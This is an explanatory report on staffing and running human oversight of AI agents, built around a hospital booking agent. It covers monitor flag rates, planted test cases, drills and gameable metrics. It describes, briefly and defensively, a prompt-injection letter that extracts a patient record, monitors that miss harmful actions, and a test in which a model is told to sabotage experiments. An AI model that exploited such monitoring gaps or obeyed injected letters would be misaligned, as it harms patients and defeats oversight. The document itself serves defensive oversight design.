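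The reviewer could instead read the transcripts on which two different checkers disagreed. This would probably turn up more errors per hour, but it would miss the errors that both checkers made. She would still need to read some transcripts at random to catch those, along with some where a mistake would do the most harm.

Sampling also works only if the reviewer can recognise errors. If she would recognise only one in ten, finding none in 300 random cases is still compatible with an error rate of about 10%. If she can't recognise any, she couldn't estimate the error rate even by reading every case.

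The problem gets worse if the developer uses her corrections to train the checker. Suppose that 1,000 of its reports contain 100 errors, 80 that reviewers can recognise and 20 that they can't. Training removes nine tenths of the errors they can recognise and none of the others. The reviewers now see eight errors instead of 80, so they trust the checker as if it were ten times better. But it still makes 28 errors, down from 100, and reviewers can't recognise 20 of them.

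Planting known errors, as the hospital could do to test its nurse, is less help here because whoever plants an error has to understand it. The test therefore can't show how reviewers would handle errors that nobody understands. Planted faults like those in AuditBench come closer to testing this, because the model's makers know the answer even if it would be very hard to work out.

When people can't judge a whole piece of work, they may still be able to judge parts of it. A reviewer who can't tell whether an AI's 200-page safety assessment is right could rerun one experiment or check whether a quotation appears in the transcript. Bowkis and colleagues accept that dividing a task this way might help, but they doubt that existing methods solve the problem of combining the parts, since the parts may all rely on the same assumption. Developers could also train a model on tasks that people can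 judge and hope that it does equally well on those they can't, but they would have no direct way to check.

In many jobs, events eventually reveal what the reviewer missed. If the hospital's AI checker wrongly approves a cancellation, the patient or her doctor will probably notice the missing scan, and the hospital can compare these cases with the checker's reports. So the hospital could reasonably rely on samples for most cancellations. But if checkers wrongly conclude that a very capable model has no hidden aims, the event that reveals their mistake might be the disaster they were meant to prevent. If people can't judge the samples and can't safely wait for the outcome, a clean report from the AI checker isn't a good enough reason to give the model more power.

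## How to set up and staff the roles

An AI checker can read everything the hospital's agent does, but someone still has to act on its warnings. That person needs time to read them, permission to stop the agent and a manager willing to hear bad news. The hospital would do better to list the possible harms and work out which people it needs to deal with them before it buys the agent. If it looks for people afterwards, it will probably give the job to whoever is free.

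### From harms to names

A booking clerk, a nurse, a doctor and an engineer will each think of different things that can go wrong, so the hospital asks them to make the list together. For each harm, they choose a check to run before release, another to run during use, and a response in case both fail.

| Harm | Before release | During use | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient misses a scan because the agent cancelled it | Staff compare the agent's proposals with their own decisions | A nurse reviews the cancellations that a monitor flags | Clerks rebook the scan and look for similar cases |
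| A stranger obtains a patient's record | A tester sends hostile letters in the sandbox; an auditor checks the claims about the privacy filter | The filter blocks letters; an alarm sounds if the agent opens a decoy record | The responder cuts off access to records; the hospital tells the patients |
| Appointments move to the wrong days | A tester changes the date format in the sandbox | A clerk watches the total number of changes | The responder suspends booking changes; clinics use printed lists |
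| An urgent test result never reaches the doctor | A tester switches the agent off and checks that results still arrive | An alarm sounds if nobody opens a result within an hour | Staff telephone the results |

The decoy record belongs to an invented patient, so the agent has no legitimate reason to open it. The post-mortem on the Hugging Face intrusion that SANS describes recommends planting fake identities and credentials for a similar reason. Each of the intruder's early probes was too weak a signal for anyone to escalate, but the use of a decoy is a strong signal.

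The wrong dates are the easiest harm to leave off the list, because the agent and the records system may each work correctly on their own. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), which draws on 22 incidents in one small system of AI agents, reports that the failures that lasted longest were in untested connections between parts that worked correctly. The hospital should therefore make one person responsible for the connection between the two systems and require the supplier to warn that person before each update.

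The hospital then decides who will hold each role.

| Role | Who holds it | What they see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | An outside firm chosen by the hospital's board | Test logs, checkpoint identifiers, any member of staff | Nothing directly, but the board won't approve release without the report |
| Adversarial tester | A specialist with no ties to the vendor | A complete copy of the agent, with invented patients | Release, until someone has repaired any serious fault |
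| Run-time overseers | Nurses and senior clerks | Flagged actions, the patient's notes and the doctors' orders | Any single action, and all booking changes |
| First responder | The duty manager, with a named deputy | Logs, total changes and the connected systems | Any function of the agent |
| Safety officer | A senior clinician | All of the above, plus complaints and overdue repairs | A restart, until she is satisfied that it is safe |

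Gaube and colleagues offer a template for recording such decisions, including how often each person checks the system and whom they contact about a problem they can't handle. They tried it on four cases. In a hiring case, it showed that two people formally shared the job of overseeing the system, so each might leave a problem to the other. The hospital can avoid this by naming one responder for each shift and stating when the deputy takes over. The four trials suggest that the template helps people find gaps, but they didn't measure whether it reduces harm.

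### Keeping duties apart

Separation of duties means nobody approves their own work. The manager of the hospital's AI project wants the agent to go live on time, so somebody else should decide whether a tester's finding is serious. An engineer who repairs a fault shouldn't be the one to confirm that the repair worked.

The overseers work in the booking office, but on safety matters they answer to the safety officer. She reports to the medical director, who isn't responsible for the project's budget or launch date. Boeing controlled the promotions of the certification staff who checked its aircraft, and the hospital would create a similar problem if the project manager decided whether to rehire the tester. However, a safety officer outside the project knows less about it and will sometimes delay a harmless change.

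A small clinic may have only two suitable people. They can share the roles as long as each checks the other's work, and the clinic can pay an outsider for a few days of testing.

### Turning findings into repairs

Suppose a tester uses a hostile letter to get another patient's record out of the agent. The safety officer classes the fault as serious and immediately stops the agent from opening records when it handles outside letters. She gives one engineer at the vendor 14 days to repair the fault. She makes one person responsible because each member of a team can assume that another is doing the work. When the engineer has finished, a second tester tries the old letters and some new ones, and the safety officer restores the function only if every letter fails.

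A less serious fault, such as reminders in the wrong language, might have a deadline of 60 days while the agent keeps running. If the deadline passes, the hospital switches off the reminders unless the medical director signs an extension with a reason and a new date. Otherwise, the vendor could postpone the repair indefinitely. The hospital may also decide that a fault isn't worth repairing, but a named person should then accept the risk in writing.

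### How many reviewers the hospital needs

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful. A monitor flags 90% of the harmful actions and, by mistake, 2% of the harmless ones. That makes about 209 flags a day, of which 9 are real warnings and about 200 are false alarms. At five minutes per flag, the review takes about 17 hours, so three people would each spend nearly six hours a day on it.

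| Change | Flags a day | Real warnings | Harmful actions the monitor misses | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 209 | 9 | 1 | 17.4 hours |
| False alarms fall to 0.5% | 59 | 9 | 1 | 4.9 hours |
| False alarms fall to 0.5%, but the monitor catches only 70% | 57 | 7 | 3 | 4.7 hours |
| The agent takes 2,500 actions a day, with the same share harmful | 52 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 4.4 hours |

If the monitor raises a quarter as many false alarms, one person can do the work of three. A vendor can easily do this by making the monitor less sensitive, as in the third case, but that leaves three times as many harmful actions unflagged. Slowing the agent down also reduces the work to what one person can handle, but clerks then have to handle the other 7,500 actions.

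The hospital could also save money by allowing only 30 seconds per flag. The review would then take less than two hours a day, but the nurse would again be approving things she hadn't had time to understand. Even with five minutes per flag, the overseers won't recognise every real warning. If they recognise 80% of the nine real warnings, they stop about seven, and nearly three harmful actions a day get past both them and the monitor.

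Three people are enough only for a five-day week. If the agent also runs at weekends, the hospital has 21 shifts a week to fill, which takes 4.2 people working five shifts each. If staff miss 15% of their shifts through holidays and illness, the hospital needs five people.

Flags also don't arrive evenly. If half of them come between nine and eleven in the morning, handling them takes almost nine hours of work, but three people can do only six in that time. The agent should therefore hold each flagged action until someone decides on it. A few hours' delay does little harm to an appointment three weeks away, but an urgent test result can't wait in the same queue.

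### Planted test cases

Only about 4% of the flags are real, and people tend to overlook things they rarely see. Airport screeners have the same problem with bombs, so many airports use threat image projection, which inserts an X-ray image of a weapon into the image of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if she spots something suspicious, and the system immediately tells her whether it was a test. If it was, she examines the bag again without the inserted image, because it could also contain a real weapon.

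In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many tests a screener must take before her score is reliable. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than chance. About 100 tests per person gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. For decisions about one person, such as compulsory retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8.

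If *r* is the reliability of a set of tests, a set *k* times as large has reliability *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Doubling the number of tests from 100 to 200 raises reliability from 0.7 to 1.4/1.7, or about 0.82. The airport's results matched this formula closely.

Each of the hospital's three overseers reads about 70 flags a day. If the safety officer includes two planted cases in each person's daily flags, they make up about 3% of the total, close to the airport's 2.9%. At that rate, an overseer sees 100 planted cases in ten weeks and 200 in 20 weeks. These numbers may not transfer exactly, since overseers may differ from one another more or less than baggage screeners do. But the hospital clearly shouldn't judge anyone by one bad week, because an overseer who catches 80% of planted cases over the long run will still catch six or fewer out of ten about one week in eight.

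The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items. Screeners found 79% of the items in 1,184 of these covert tests. A screener whose score on the planted images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% better odds of finding the real item, so the planted images do measure something useful. But screeners scored higher on them than on the covert tests, possibly because some of the images are too easy to recognise. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners rated 24% of a sample of planted images as showing artifacts, which are visual flaws that can reveal that an image is a test. Scores on the planted images at Buser and colleagues' airport also rose over the four years, but the data don't show whether the screeners became more skilled or learned the images.

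Planted cases may also help people find real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, when only one display in ten contained a T. The students found more of the rare Ts, with hardly any false alarms, when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T. In another experiment, students looked for both T and O, and the extra displays helped mainly with whichever letter appeared in them more often. If the hospital plants only wrongly cancelled scans, its overseers may get no better at noticing a letter addressed to the wrong patient. The safety officer should plant cases of every harm on the list that an overseer could catch.

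### Rotation and practice without the AI

European rules allow airport screeners to inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a stretch. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, tested whether people can work longer. In a laboratory, 71 professional screeners inspected images for an hour, with or without a break every 20 minutes. Neither group became worse at telling threats from harmless objects, but those without breaks reported more distress.

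In a four-month study at an airport, 22 screeners could work for up to an hour at a time and stop earlier if they felt tired. They stopped after about 35 minutes on average and considered about 30 minutes ideal. Their detection rate fell during a session only when they were inspecting many images per minute. However, the longest sessions may have come from people who were still fresh, which would make long sessions look safer than they are.

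These results suggest that the hospital should limit the pace of the work as well as its duration. Reading a patient's notes for five minutes is different from glancing at a suitcase, so the hospital should find its own limit, for example by comparing how many planted cases people catch early and late in a session.

If the hospital limits each person to four hours of review a day, it needs five overseers instead of three for the same 17 hours. The overseers can spend the rest of the day booking appointments by hand, which keeps them in practice for when the agent is off. The evidence for this kind of practice is indirect. Bainbridge recommended it for plant operators, and the colonoscopy studies do not establish how quickly skill fades. The hospital could learn more by switching the agent off in one clinic for a morning each month and recording how many appointments the staff manage and how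 many mistakes they make.

### Drills and weekend cover

A drill tests the whole response, from the first alert until the agent stops, while a planted case tests whether one overseer notices a fault. The safety officer chooses a day for the drill and tells only one colleague. That day, she puts wrong dates into the calendar for some invented patients and measures how long it takes someone to suspend booking changes. The colleague stays by the phone to end the drill if it starts to affect real patients.

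Responders should also use their AI tools during drills. Otherwise, they may first learn during an incident that a model will refuse to help, as happened to Hugging Face's responders.

Some drills should be at night and on weekends, since all three alerts that reached OpenAI's responders in June and July fell on weekends. If six people share on-call duty, each is on call one week in six. A deputy can answer if the person on call misses a page, but a failed phone network could stop the page from reaching either of them. The agent should therefore lose its booking permission automatically if neither answers within ten minutes.

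The on-call person also needs a written handover that lists every open alert and what people have learned about it. On 5 July, the leaders of OpenAI's response didn't know about the agents' message board, which their colleagues had found eight days earlier.

### What overseers say about the work

All of this assumes people will keep doing the job conscientiously, which is more likely if they can see the point of it. In their 2025 workshops on checking an AI system's grades, Faas and colleagues also asked the 12 participants, all of whom had grading experience, what they needed from such a job. Each group discussed the checking task after doing it, then designed a better screen on paper in a second session.

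One participant, who had regraded the answers instead of overseeing the AI, said the answers' format had brought back old habits. Four needs emerged from the discussions: a clear role, some understanding of the AI's abilities and reasoning, a meaningful contribution, and contact with other people or with the AI.

Two groups left out the choice to accept or reject each answer, to discourage people from regrading everything. All four grouped or sorted the answers to find the ones most worth checking. One group added a "Board of Shame" where graders could share strange answers. Another gave the AI a human-like name and appearance, which Faas and colleagues warn could increase bias. The groups never tried their designs on real grading, so nobody knows whether they would help people catch more errors.

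A later study, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), followed overseers in a real job for three months. Eight tutors on a university statistics course oversaw an AI learning assistant used by 159 students. Each tutor read at least five anonymised conversations a week and commented on how the assistant should have behaved. The researchers attended twelve weekly meetings, ran two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

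The tutors found the workload manageable and had enough freedom in how they did the work. But they called it repetitive, and one described the task as "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". They also felt cut off from the students and didn't know whether their comments changed anything.

In the ninth week, the researchers introduced six changes. Tutors could now:

- filter conversations
- save conversations for later
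- receive comments on their own feedback
- share conversations with other tutors
- send messages to students
- see the assistant behave differently, because the researchers had rewritten its instructions using the tutors' earlier comments.

The tutors most valued the filter and the sharing. In the questionnaires, all but one felt more competent at the task than before. However, all but one also rated their connection to other people the same or lower. Faas and colleagues suggest that sharing made them more aware of the contact they still lacked.

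The new interface left two problems unsolved. The tutors still doubted that their work mattered, because the assistant had changed only once in response to it. They also had no agreed standard for good behaviour. One tutor noticed that they had judged the same kind of behaviour to be a problem in one chat and the opposite in another. People can use an interface to see that they disagree, but someone in charge has to decide how the assistant should behave.

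Eight tutors on one course can't represent overseers in general, and they had only about three weeks with the new interface. The study also had no comparison group and examined how the tutors experienced the work, so it can't show whether they caught more faults.

The hospital could still avoid both problems with little effort. Each week the safety officer can tell the overseers what happened after their refusals, including whether the patient needed the scan and what the vendor changed. The medical director can write down when two scans count as duplicates and settle disagreements between overseers. The hospital should be more careful about using the agent to teach its overseers. Some tutors enjoyed learning from the assistant, but Faas and colleagues warn that people who learn from a system may become less able to judge it independently.

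### Reviews and dissent

Suppose an overseer approves cancelling a patient's scan and realises an hour later that this was wrong. If she expects a reprimand, she may keep quiet, and the patient will miss the scan. In a blame-free review, reviewers ask what she could see at the time, how long she had and why approving seemed reasonable. The answers may lead to a change that also helps the next overseer, such as showing both doctors' orders on one screen.

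There is little direct evidence that such reviews make AI systems safer, but punishing honest mistakes gives people an obvious reason to hide them. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores on planted images. The hospital would do better to use low scores to decide who needs training or a lighter workload. Deliberately falsifying a log is not an honest mistake, and someone other than the review's leader should deal with it.

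Overseers also need a way to object when their manager is the problem. Robodebt's front-line staff told their managers that the scheme was wrong, but it continued. At the hospital, an overseer who thinks five minutes per flag is too short can write to the safety officer, who must reply in writing within ten working days. If the reply doesn't satisfy her, she can go to the board or the regulator. While her complaint is open, nobody named in it may discipline her without the board's agreement. She can also speak privately to the auditor, who chooses which staff to interview.

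In a team of five, an anonymous channel would protect a team member less than it seems to, because her manager could probably guess who wrote the complaint. Some complaints will also be mistaken, and answering them takes time.

### Measuring whether the roles work

The hospital can measure how well the roles work, but people can improve each number without making patients any safer.

| Measure | What it can show | How people can game it | A partial remedy |
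|---|---|---|---|
| Share of planted faults caught | Whether overseers notice known kinds of fault | Learn to recognise the tests, or refuse everything | Change the cases often, and count harmless actions refused |
| Time to stop | How quickly people respond | Start the clock late, or hold drills at quiet times | Start at the first harmful action, and choose times at random |
| Share of findings repaired | Whether reports lead to changes | Report many trivial faults, or close findings without a retest | Count serious faults separately, and have a tester confirm each repair |

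*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a version of the first measure for AI companies. A company would instruct a model to sabotage experiments or manipulate results in a closed copy of its working environment, then report what share of these actions its oversight caught. The proposal acknowledges that a controlled test doesn't quite measure how well the company oversees its real work. The hospital's planted cases have the same limitation.

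The measured time to stop an agent depends heavily on the starting point. The agent that moved appointments to the wrong days was stopped 2 hours and 45 minutes after its first wrong change, but only 30 minutes after an incident was declared. A median can also hide the failure that matters most. If nine drills take five minutes each and a tenth, on a Sunday, takes six hours, the median is still five minutes.

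Detection can take much longer than it did at the hospital. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* describes a system in which past incidents took between 13 hours and 60 days to detect. People looking at what users saw caught about 70% of the 22 incidents, while automated tests caught almost none. A new program now checks daily for known kinds of failure, but it found none of four incidents its developers had held back to test it. This evidence is weak because it comes from one small system, but it is a good reason for the hospital to keep someone looking at the letters and bookings that patients receive.

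The share of findings repaired can also overstate progress. If testers report 50 faults and the vendor repairs the 45 trivial ones, it can claim a 90% repair rate with all five serious faults still open. A manager could raise the rate further by hiring a tester who finds fewer faults.

The hospital should therefore compare all three measures with what happens to patients. If overseers catch 95% of the planted cancellations but just as many patients miss scans as before, the planted cases are probably too easy or of the wrong kind.
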